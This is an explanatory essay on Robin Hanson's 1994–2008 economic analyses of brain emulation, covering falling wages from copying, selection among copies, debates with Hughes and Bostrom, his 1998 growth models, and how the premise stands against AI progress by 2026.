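# Robin Hanson's early economics of brain emulation, 1994 to 2008

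## Uploading, and why Hanson expected it before artificial intelligence

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. Between 1994 and 2008 he wrote a series of essays and papers about software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person does. Nobody has yet built such software. Hanson used the ordinary tools of economics to study how these copies would affect wages, population and the growth of the world economy. The series began with a magazine essay in March 1994, included several growth models in 1998, and ended with a 2008 article for engineers. He later wrote a book on the subject, *The Age of Em* (2016).

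The series starts from Hanson's guess that engineers would copy a human mind before anyone worked out how to design one. If so, the first machines able to do almost any human job would have human memories, skills and motives, and economists already know a good deal about how people with those motives behave.

### What an upload is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) uses "upload" to mean a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Neuroscientists would first have to model the brain's small units, which might be synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), single cells or clusters of cells. Each model only has to describe how a unit's state changes as signals arrive and what signals it sends on. Technicians would then take apart a real brain and record every unit, its current state and its connections. Finally, a computer would run all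 the unit models together, connected as the units were in the brain.

Hanson thought, on physical grounds, that good enough unit models exist. Each piece of the brain interacts with a limited set of other pieces in a finite number of ways. Small disturbances do not seriously disrupt a brain, so small errors in the model should not either. He thought it extremely unlikely that exotic quantum effects spanning the brain matter, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested they might. He left open whether an upload would feel anything, but it would act as if it did, which is enough for analyzing wages.

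Hanson expected that a brain model that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide. A good model would also need some connection to the world, though crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics.

He compared the procedure to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. Suppose a company depends on an old payroll program whose authors have all died. A programmer who knows the language it uses can translate it line by line for a new computer without learning how it calculates overtime. In uploading, the unit models correspond to the language, and the recorded states and connections correspond to the program. The result is software with human intelligence, made without a theory of how intelligence works.

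In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson called the same thing a whole brain emulation and was more specific about the scan. It should show the location and type of each part of each neuron, including the synapses and the branches that carry signals in and out.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of uploading predates Hanson's work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an operation for it in 1988. In the version retold in *Pattern Identity*, a later text on the subject, a robot surgeon opens an anaesthetised patient's skull and lays on the brain a hand covered with microscopic instruments, which scan the first few millimetres of tissue.

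In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated from the circuitry of the retina that matching a whole brain takes about ten trillion operations a second, and he expected computers to be powerful enough in less than fifty years. He differed from Hanson on software. He thought imitating nervous systems directly was very slow work, partly because examining a working brain is so tedious, and he favoured building robots that gain abilities a few at a time, much as animals did in evolution.

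Hanson's essay appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. Moravec commented on a draft, and many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the Extropians mailing list. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the group as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians active online in the 1990s. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.) Hanson has since rejected the libertarian label for himself.

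Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to *Robin Hanson*, his author page at Reason, and then began graduate study in economics. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, he said he chose economics because people who speculated about the future usually knew more physics or biology than social science. He began the upload essay over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year, as an attempt to correct that imbalance. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he complained that careful science fiction often joined reasonable physics to "laughable economic assumptions", while professional economists almost never looked at specific future technologies.

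### The economics the argument needs

Adding workers without adding equipment usually lowers the wage for each. If a bakery's fifth baker raises output from 400 loaves a day to 460, that baker's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker, is 60 loaves. A profit-seeking owner will not pay the baker more than 60 loaves are worth, and competition from other bakeries keeps the wage from settling much below that. A sixth baker has to queue for the ovens and adds only 40 loaves. If the six are interchangeable, none of them can then hold out for more than the value of 40 loaves.

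Machines can raise or lower wages. A machine complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article gives the example of cars in the 1920s. Cheap mass production raised the pay of machinists and car designers, because much more money depended on a good design, and lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands.

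Economists have argued for two centuries about which effect is stronger. David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefits every class, but he retracted this in 1821, in a new chapter of the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His example is an employer who spends £13,000 a year on supporting workers. One year, half of them build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. The employer's profit and total capital are unchanged, but more of the capital is now in the machine. Only £5,500 is left to employ labour the next year, so some of the workers lose their jobs.

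Thomas Malthus had supplied the theory of population in 1798. In a valley where farm wages are well above what a family needs, couples marry earlier and more of their children live. Each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last, so wages fall to subsistence, the level that only just keeps a family going. A better plough raises wages for a generation or two, until the population grows and wages return to that level. Much of the industrial world escaped this because output grew faster than the population. Hanson's forecast of falling wages applies the same theory to emulated workers, who can multiply as fast as factories can build computers.

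Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives the approximate number of years a quantity takes to double. In the 2008 article, world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) doubles about every 15 years, which is growth of a little under 5% a year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so Moravec's observation that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years means it doubled about every two years. In his essay, Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At Moravec's pace, computing improves a hundredfold in about thirteen years, so an error of that size about the brain would shift the forecast by about that long.

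### The premise in steps

The 1994 argument that uploads come first goes as follows.

1. Computers keep improving until they match the processing power of a human brain.
2. Designing a mind from scratch is still an unsolved problem at that point, because it is among the hardest design tasks people have ever tried.
3. Neuroscientists have meanwhile learned to model small brain units, although they remain ignorant of the brain's larger organisation.
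4. Technicians can therefore copy a brain that nobody could have designed.
5. Until then no machine can stand in for a human mind, so human labour stays valuable, and investors have good reason to pay for the first uploads.

By "valuable" Hanson meant that removing a substantial fraction of human labour would remove a substantial fraction of output. In a footnote he sketched a model in which output is roughly a power of labour multiplied by a power of capital. The power on labour might be two-thirds, which is close to the share of income that goes directly to wages in rich countries. Halving the workforce would then cut output by more than a third, to about 63% of its original level (0.5 to the power of two-thirds). Specialised programs and gadgets might make everyone far richer without changing this, as long as they still need people to work with them.

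The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, which together amount to a bet on which of two research fields would be slower. Hanson based his view of AI's difficulty on his impression from nine years in the field, and he added that many AI researchers disagreed. He thought 1994 hardware might be good enough to run a slow artificial contract lawyer, if anyone knew how to write the software.

Treating the two fields as separate is also a problem, because progress towards uploading could speed up artificial intelligence. Moravec expected robot builders to take hints from biology along the way, and such hints are useful long before the full set of unit models is ready.

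Hanson still favored uploading in 2008. His IEEE Spectrum article considers the view that human-level AI will follow soon after brain-level hardware. It also considers the view that AI mainly lacks knowledge, which was the idea behind Cyc, a database that had collected millions of pieces of common sense over 23 years, mostly by hand. He found both approaches interesting but thought neither was likely to succeed soon. He guessed that copying the brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. He thought fast, cheap computers and scans were a few decades off, and that the unit models might well take longer.

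### How the premise stands in December 2026

AI has moved much faster than step 2 allows. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In testing before release, the models also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The best system still fails on more than half of the freelance projects, and the index excludes physical work. Human labour has therefore not lost its value, and step 5 holds for now.

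Brain emulation has reached the fruit fly. FlyWire, a project that maps fly brains, published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in October 2024. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* announced a map of the male's entire central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the female brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form a memory because the model's synapses do not change with experience. That is a serious gap for Hanson's purposes, since an upload that could not learn would soon be of little use to an employer.

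The human brain is much further off. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse that works out at $100 to $300 a neuron, nearly all of it for human proofreading.

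Of the steps Hanson described, computer hardware has progressed most nearly as he expected. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations on large computer clusters that approach the scale of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. The models of individual cells are the weakest part, as Hanson suspected in 2008. Researchers cannot yet infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections, they do not know which biological details a faithful copy needs, and nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", about what Hanson wrote of the scans and computers eighteen years ago.

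Uploading never had the resources that artificial intelligence had, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A defender of the premise could fairly cite this to explain slow progress in the neuroscience, but it does little to defend the forecast, because the reason for the shortage of money was already visible in the 1994 essay. Developers can sell a language model that only half works and use the revenue to build the next one, whereas a half-working human upload is, on Hanson's own account, a person going mad. Investors in uploading would therefore have to fund nearly all of the development before they earned anything from it.

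The systems that got ahead fit neither of the essay's routes. Hanson contrasted writing a mind from scratch, which requires understanding it, with copying a brain, which does not. Engineers today write a training procedure and run it on an enormous amount of human writing and other data, and the system gains its abilities through that training. As with porting, they need no theory of how the finished system thinks, but they train it on what people have produced instead of copying a particular person's brain.

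Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches the outputs without the inner causes. The distinction may be a little less clear for a trained model of the brain itself. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train such a model on five years of new data, amid doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

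No AI system can yet do every job a person can, so strictly neither AI nor uploading has come first. But AI went from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, while brain emulation has produced a fly that cannot learn. Uploads would now come first only if AI stalled for a long time. This weakens some of Hanson's later arguments more than others. A trained model is as easy to copy as an upload would be, so conclusions that depend only on easy copying still apply. Conclusions that depend on the copies being people, who want things and would refuse to work below some wage, need a separate argument before they can be applied to AI.

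## The 1994 essay: copying, falling wages and selection among copies

The economic argument of *If Uploads Come First* assumes that engineers can already make uploads. A technician can then copy an upload's brain state to a second computer while the original keeps running. The copy needs no childhood or schooling and can start work at once. Copies can multiply as long as someone pays for the computers and the uploads agree to be copied.

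### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no preference about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether its wages covered some minimum standard of living.

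The copy can even start out in debt. If wages are far enough above her minimum, a lender can advance the price of a new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. She may also like the company of copies or dislike competing with them. Hanson combined all of this into her minimum acceptable wage, the lowest expected income at which she would agree to more copies.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that clients would hire four times as many if the price halved. One lawyer is uploaded. The computer, electricity and space for each copy cost $5,000 a year, including loan repayments. She wants each copy to have another $15,000 to spend, so the lowest wage she will accept for a copy is $20,000. The first copy earns $80,000 more than that and the second earns nearly as much, so she has the same reason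 to agree to both. Copying continues until the wage falls to $20,000. At a fifth of the old price, clients employ 25 times as many lawyers, or 250,000, and nearly all of them are copies of one woman. If demand were weaker, there would be fewer copies, but the wage would still fall to $20,000.

The number of willing uploads makes little difference. If the number of copies doubles in each round, one upload becomes more than 250,000 in 18 rounds, and ten uploads get there in 15. The other lawyers are no better off if most uploads refuse, because the few who accept can fill every vacancy. Hanson's one condition, given in a footnote, was that there be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep their wages high.

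The same process would extend to trades where no upload had training. If the wage there exceeded an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning the trade, lenders would pay to train copies.

### How far the wage falls

Suppose a second lawyer becomes an upload and would accept $8,000 a year on top of the $5,000 for hardware. Her copies bring the wage down to $13,000, and nobody makes more copies of the first lawyer. The wage therefore depends on the capable upload who will accept the least. Hanson meant the least pay for a given amount of work, so a fast worker could be hired over a slow one and still earn more per hour.

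He described two points at which wages could stop falling. The first is a limit set by values, where almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, where a lower standard of living would reduce an upload's output so much that it could not afford even that standard. If an upload in the example needs $1,000 of rest and recreation a year to work properly, subsistence is $6,000.

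| Stage in the invented example | Yearly wage | Lawyers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| First lawyer's minimum | $20,000 | 250,000 |
| Second lawyer's minimum | $13,000 | about 590,000 |
| Subsistence | $6,000 | about 2.8 million |

Hanson thought that if people kept their present values, wages would stop falling while still well above subsistence, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages. But he expected selection to change those values. Selection is slow among ordinary humans: the Hutterites, a religious group, averaged nine children a family for a century and are still a tiny minority. An upload who accepts low wages could have thousands of copies within a few years, all starting with exactly the same values. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since their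 copies would be the most likely to repay loans. Hanson added that someone might use drugs or torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state each time, to find out what made them more willing. He did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Even so, he did not expect uploads "to become as poor as possible". In his account, selection favours the families that earn the highest long-term return on everything they spend, including spending on copies, training and leisure. Families that copy too little hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, while those that copy for the pleasure of being numerous grow quickly at first, then lose out because many of their copies earn too little to justify their cost. Leisure can survive if it adds more to output than it costs. Successful families would keep a weekly evening off that costs $500 a year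 if it added $800 to the value of a worker's output, but not if it added $200. Children would mostly disappear, because copying an adult costs far less than raising a child for two decades.

Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy could be sent into a venture that would pay very well if it succeeded but would probably fail, leaving the copy unable to pay for its computer. Many people would refuse, regarding failure as death. Others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copying. Hanson expected the second group to prosper. A family with thousands of copies in separate ventures can judge each venture by its average payoff, because the gains and losses even out. It has to be more careful with bets on its whole fortune. A bet that is equally likely to triple its wealth or cut it to a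 tenth in a year gains 55% on average, but one good year and one bad year leave the family with 30% of what it had. In a footnote, Hanson therefore predicted values roughly logarithmic in the returns of each short period, so that halving a fortune would count against a bet as much as doubling it would count in favour.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib about Hanson's later book, asked why the copies would not mostly be of the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". The 1994 essay comes close to that conclusion. Hanson expected selection to eliminate "frills" that do not contribute enough to long-term productivity, though he gave no evidence on how much leisure an upload would need to be productive. However, he suggested that an upload in a family of a million copies would try hard to differ from the others, including in its values.

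### Where the argument could fail

Hanson saw that a few willing uploads would lead to a very low wage only if there were competition, and that a copy family might prefer to limit its numbers. Training an upload is expensive and copying it afterwards is cheap, as with software, so he expected some families to sell their work well above the cost of one more copy and to decide centrally how many copies to make. In the invented example, a family with no rivals and a cost of $20,000 a copy would maximize its profit by charging $40,000. It would supply 62,500 lawyers and make a profit of $1.25 billion a year. Human lawyers' pay would still fall by 60%.

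Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that such restraint could be stable. He described groups of related emulations that share values so completely that each member would accept deletion for the group. Such a group could "refrain from excess reproduction" without contracts or courts and spend the profits on improving its members. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are expensive to maintain as copies adapt to different jobs, and that property rights and contracts provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. He accepted that copies of one highly trained emulation would cooperate somewhat more easily.

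But restraint within one family does not stop a second family from entering the trade. In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview with io9 while he was writing his book, Hanson said the wage would be the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Where training is very expensive, that third amount could be large and persist for years.

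Limits on lending would slow the process more than stop it. If a computer costs $10,000 and the first copies each earn $80,000 a year above their minimum, one copy's yearly surplus would buy eight more computers. A ban on loans would mainly change who profits, because outside investors could no longer share in the copies' earnings. Hanson's case that ordinary people could gain depends on those investors.

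Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Most of an upload's first co-workers would be human, and workers learn much of a job by watching co-workers, so running an upload faster than the humans around it would often not be worth the extra hardware. These are reasons to expect wages to fall more slowly, starting with desk work. Janitors would be less protected than they seem, though, because displaced programmers could apply for their jobs.

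A more serious difficulty is that the lawyer's minimum matters only if her consent is required. As quoted in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan objected that humans would at first control which brains they copied and where the copies woke up, and could enslave the copies. Hanson answered that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He also told io9 that slavery pays little when wages are near subsistence. That holds once wages have fallen, but early on, when a copy costs $5,000 a year and earns $100,000, an owner who pays it nothing keeps $95,000. Hanson himself warned in the essay of pirates who steal one copy and torture millions of duplicates into working.

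### Who would gain, and what Hanson advised

Hanson argued that almost everyone could be better off even as wages fell. More workers produce more, so total wealth should rise, and people who own part of that wealth can live on the returns. For this to work, people would need to own a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and a large part of upload wages would have to go to repaying those loans. He advised readers to diversify, save more, and look for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

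How well this works depends on what people own beforehand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a household earns $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from shares and property. If its wages disappear, its asset income must rise sixfold to replace them. For a household with the same wages but only $500 of asset income, the rise must be about a hundredfold. Hanson admitted that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. Much later, commenting on the sociologist Steve Fuller's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he expected capital ownership to remain highly unequal. If so, "almost everyone" gains only with some transfer from those who own a great deal.

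If voters forced politicians to act, Hanson wanted the politicians to tax uploads and copying and pay the losers, because a ban would give up the extra wealth altogether. He thought a ban would probably fail anyway, since without a world government some country would develop uploads, and even with one, people might copy themselves in secret.

He opposed delay for a different reason. Computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy. Copies of the first few dozen people could then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. This argument concerns inequality among people who want to be copied. A household with few assets might benefit from delay, which would give it time to save or to win a share of the gains through politics.

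Finally, he thought uploads were less likely to revolt if they lived among humans and used the same banks, markets and laws. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but some of their best friends are tall, and blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advised against sending uploads into space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. His advice on taxes limits his own remedy, because compensating humans for larger losses requires a heavier tax.

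### The debate with James Hughes

Hughes attacked the essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few successful uploads ruled the rest. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and answered on a transhumanist mailing list, where the two argued for several weeks. Hanson was right that he had not predicted a ruling elite and had proposed a tax. Hughes apologised for his polemical tone but pointed out, also correctly, that the essay recommends the tax only as something for politicians to do under pressure.

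Hughes thought most people had good reason to doubt that they would share in the new wealth, since they already felt that unaccountable elites controlled their institutions. He wanted a basic income guarantee that would not depend on owning shares, regulation to slow the transition, and limits on copying. He argued that only existing people have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Law could also change what selection favours, for instance by capping the working week at 50 hours or reserving 30% of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment.

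Hanson replied that he had described what would happen with little regulation because economists usually start there, not because he recommended it. He also asked whom Hughes would take from and give to. People in this world could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied often or seldom, which makes eight classes. If a family has a million copies earning $1 a year each, and a human has $20,000, the human is 20,000 times richer than any one copy, but the family as a whole is 50 times richer than the human. Humans might also look poor relative to what they need to survive, because an upload needs so much less. Hanson thought the poorest of all might be the people who would never exist because copying was limited.

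Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". He later conceded that whether to treat a copy family as one rich individual or many poor ones was a serious problem, and he suggested a legislature with one house for personalities and another for bodies. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately and giving moral weight to people who might exist. On that view, raising wages by preventing most uploads from existing does great moral harm. Much of the disagreement is about how to count copies and possible people, which economics cannot settle. Hanson's demand for detail was still fair. Years later, in *Em Redistribution*, he showed that ordinary transfers based on individual income would take money from humans and give it to emulations, and so from the descendants of less successful people to those of more successful people.

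Hanson argued that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. In his example, the hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost $1,000,000 a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies would not report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently, or work out how many people it took to make each product. Every country would have to enforce the law this way, because any country without it would attract the business.

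Hanson guessed that regulation could not raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, but gave no calculation. Hughes replied that states keep labour laws despite widespread evasion, and that better technology could make detection cheap, as automatic cameras do for speeding. He agreed that the rules would need global governance.

### Bostrom on what selection might remove

In his closing remarks, Hughes recommended a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as a better response to Hanson than his own. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) accepted Hanson's account of population: uploads could multiply faster than output grows, which would drive average income back down. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. Settling space at the speed of light would not prevent this, Bostrom argued,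 because available resources would grow only as roughly the square of the time elapsed. After 20 periods, resources would have grown 400-fold, while a population that doubled every period would have grown about a millionfold.

Bostrom worried more about what competition would do to minds than about poverty. In one of his scenarios, uploads replace more and more of their abilities with specialised modules they buy, first for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives, until nothing conscious is left. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete. Hanson's rule about leisure permits the second outcome if play adds nothing to output. As in Hanson's wage argument, a few willing people are enough to start the process, and Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some would copy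 themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead.

Hanson and Bostrom disagreed about what would count as an acceptable result. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied that they could leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom thought it would be a disaster if people who still enjoyed life held a dwindling share of the world's resources, even if nobody robbed them, because the rest would go to things of no value. He doubted that markets would prevent this, because property rights might fail, the values of later generations might drift, and each person who wanted such lives to continue would leave it to others to pay for them.

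Bostrom proposed taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that it could work only under a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a widely shared moral code. He did not claim that his bad scenarios were the likely course of events, and he warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

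Shulman later pointed out that copying would make such a power easier to build. A government could save the state of one trusted official, run copies to watch every resident, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties changed. These copies might serve as the inspectors Hanson thought a wage law would need. Shulman noted that they could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

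## The 1998 models: what machine workers would do to growth and wages

In 1998 Hanson turned from single trades to the growth of the whole economy, and was sceptical at first. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published that June, he asked what a new technology would have to do to make output grow as fast as computing power.

His answer starts with the return investors want. People would rather have things now than later, by about 3% a year in his estimate, and the richer they expect to become, the less reason they have to save. Investors therefore want a return of about 5% a year if consumption per person grows 2% a year, and would want about 43% if it grew 40%. For growth that fast to last, even the least profitable project they fund would have to return about 43%.

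Large gains in a few industries do not achieve this. Rival teams race to be first into any promising project and start as soon as it looks barely worth doing, so the race uses up most of the extra return. Bottlenecks limit the gains further. Hanson wrote that free electricity would change little in the short run, because most of what consumers pay covers transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper quickly, but businesses also needed professionals who understood both computers and the work at hand, and training them took years. A technology would have to improve "almost all forms of capital", and he knew of none that did. All technologies together might do so by about 2150. He extrapolated that date from a two-century rise in the share of capital used to make more capital, and his estimate for 1750 came from just two countries.

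Machine workers are a plausible exception. Nearly every project needs labour, and copying a trained machine removes the wait for training.

### Machines that count as labour

Hanson modelled these workers that September, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He started from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α percent. Hanson changed the model by making labour the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. Intelligent machines therefore add to the supply of labour, while ordinary computers make labour more productive.

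While intelligent machines cost too much, nobody builds them. The wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person, as wages have in practice.

Hanson worked out what a computer has to earn to find out when investors would start building machine workers. Suppose a computer costs $10,000, prices halve every two years and the interest rate is 5%. A buyer who waits a year pays about $7,100 and collects $500 in interest, so a computer bought today must earn about $3,400 in its first year. A machine worker at the same price must earn as much. As long as workers earn more than that, investors build more machines, and the wage falls until it reaches about $3,400. Two years later the machine costs $5,000 and the wage is about $1,700.

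From then on, human wages halve every two years unless interest rates rise very rapidly. In the model, wages can fall below what a human needs to live on.

### Where 45% growth comes from

When inputs multiply together, their growth rates add, each weighted by its exponent. Hanson assumed steady growth and a constant interest rate. Under those conditions K grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster than output, by the rate at which computer prices fall, because each dollar buys more of them. Collecting the terms gives:

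growth = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Dividing by a number below one accounts for reinvestment, since extra output is invested in capital that produces more output. Once machines dominate the workforce, labour grows as fast as the stock of computers, so the human population drops out of the formula and both α and γ weight computer prices.

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the population grows 1.5% a year, technology grows 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. He also tried a version in which people keep some jobs because customers want a human, for example because being served by one confers status. In that version, human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05.

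| Contribution to growth, in % a year | Human workers | Machine workers | Machines, with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Human population | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Falling computer prices | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Total | 2.1 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth of output | 4.3 | 45 | 31 |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

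The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, doubling about every ten months. Computing hardware has already grown at that pace from a small base. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025).

Hanson noted that human incomes could rise rapidly if humans kept a constant share of the world's capital. But people who own little could first see their incomes fall for years. Suppose a household earns $50,000 in wages and $500 a year from shares. If wages halve every two years and asset income grows 45% a year, its total income falls to about $13,400 in the sixth year and takes about ten years to recover. Even this recovery requires the household to keep its share of the world's capital, so it cannot sell its investments to get through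 the bad years.

If only humans can do some jobs, wages eventually rise along with output. In the example, wages first fall to a fifth of their old level, then grow about 30% a year and pass the old level after five to six years, provided everyone can move into the remaining jobs.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Hanson ignored wear and tear and assumed that new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. Neither simplification affects the 45% if capital wears out at a steady rate and takes a fixed time to build, because the formula depends only on how fast the returns on capital change. Including wear and building delays would lower the level of output, and the delays would also slow the move to the new growth rate.

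He did not include land as a separate input either. But his exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%, much as if a fixed input such as land accounted for 23% of production. That is cautious, since Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share below 5%. When Hanson raised all three exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell to less than six months.

The assumption about computer prices matters far more. Hanson let them fall at the same rate however many machines people built. If they stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same rate his example gives for an economy with falling computer prices but no machine workers. In the IEEE Spectrum article ten years later, Hanson said that being able to make workers as fast as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth. The increase is smaller in the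 1998 example with constant computer prices, where machine workers raise growth from 2.9% to 4.3%.

A smaller fixed input would make the result less dependent on computer prices. If the exponents added up to 0.95, technology growth of 1% would be enough for output to grow 20% a year.

Hanson also tried letting technology and computer prices improve as producers gained experience. He chose the learning rates to reproduce today's 16-year doubling time. Cutting human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortened the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated continually instead of settling at a steady rate. The chosen learning rates had already put the economy very close to that point, so the result is weak evidence of how many jobs machines would really have to take to speed up growth this much. Hanson used fixed rates of progress for his main estimates to avoid relying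 on such effects.

### The rising sea of machine tasks

In the simple model, machines become able to do every human job at once. Hanson's next version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. The jobs complement one another, so a computer that takes over bookkeeping makes the remaining human jobs more valuable.

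In this version, the wage is proportional to output per person times the share of jobs humans still do. When computers take over the first quarter of jobs, the human share falls from 100% to 75%, and ordinary growth can easily make up for that. When computers go from 75% of jobs to 95%, the human share falls from 25% to 5%, and output per person must grow fivefold just to keep wages level. Wages can therefore rise for a very long time before they fall steeply.

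Machines could replace human workers quickly. Hanson supposed that humans' advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines' share of jobs rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages drop by about a quarter.

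In 2008 Hanson illustrated this with a landscape beside an ocean. The high ground represents the tasks where people have the greatest advantage, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. Machines do the tasks under water, and the water rises as they become cheaper or smarter. If the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods an enormous number of jobs. Hanson expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, because an emulation's relative abilities on most tasks would be close to a human's.

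Today's AI systems are much more uneven. They can handle advanced mathematics but still fail at many ordinary freelance projects. Machines like these are more likely to take over some kinds of work before others, which gives some workers more time to move to jobs that machines can't yet do.

In the long run, wages depend on the jobs where humans have the greatest advantage over machines. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but if it keeps increasing quickly enough towards the top of the range of jobs, wages can go on rising. Hanson got the same pattern when he treated hardware, software and education as separate inputs.

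### Ford's missing consumers

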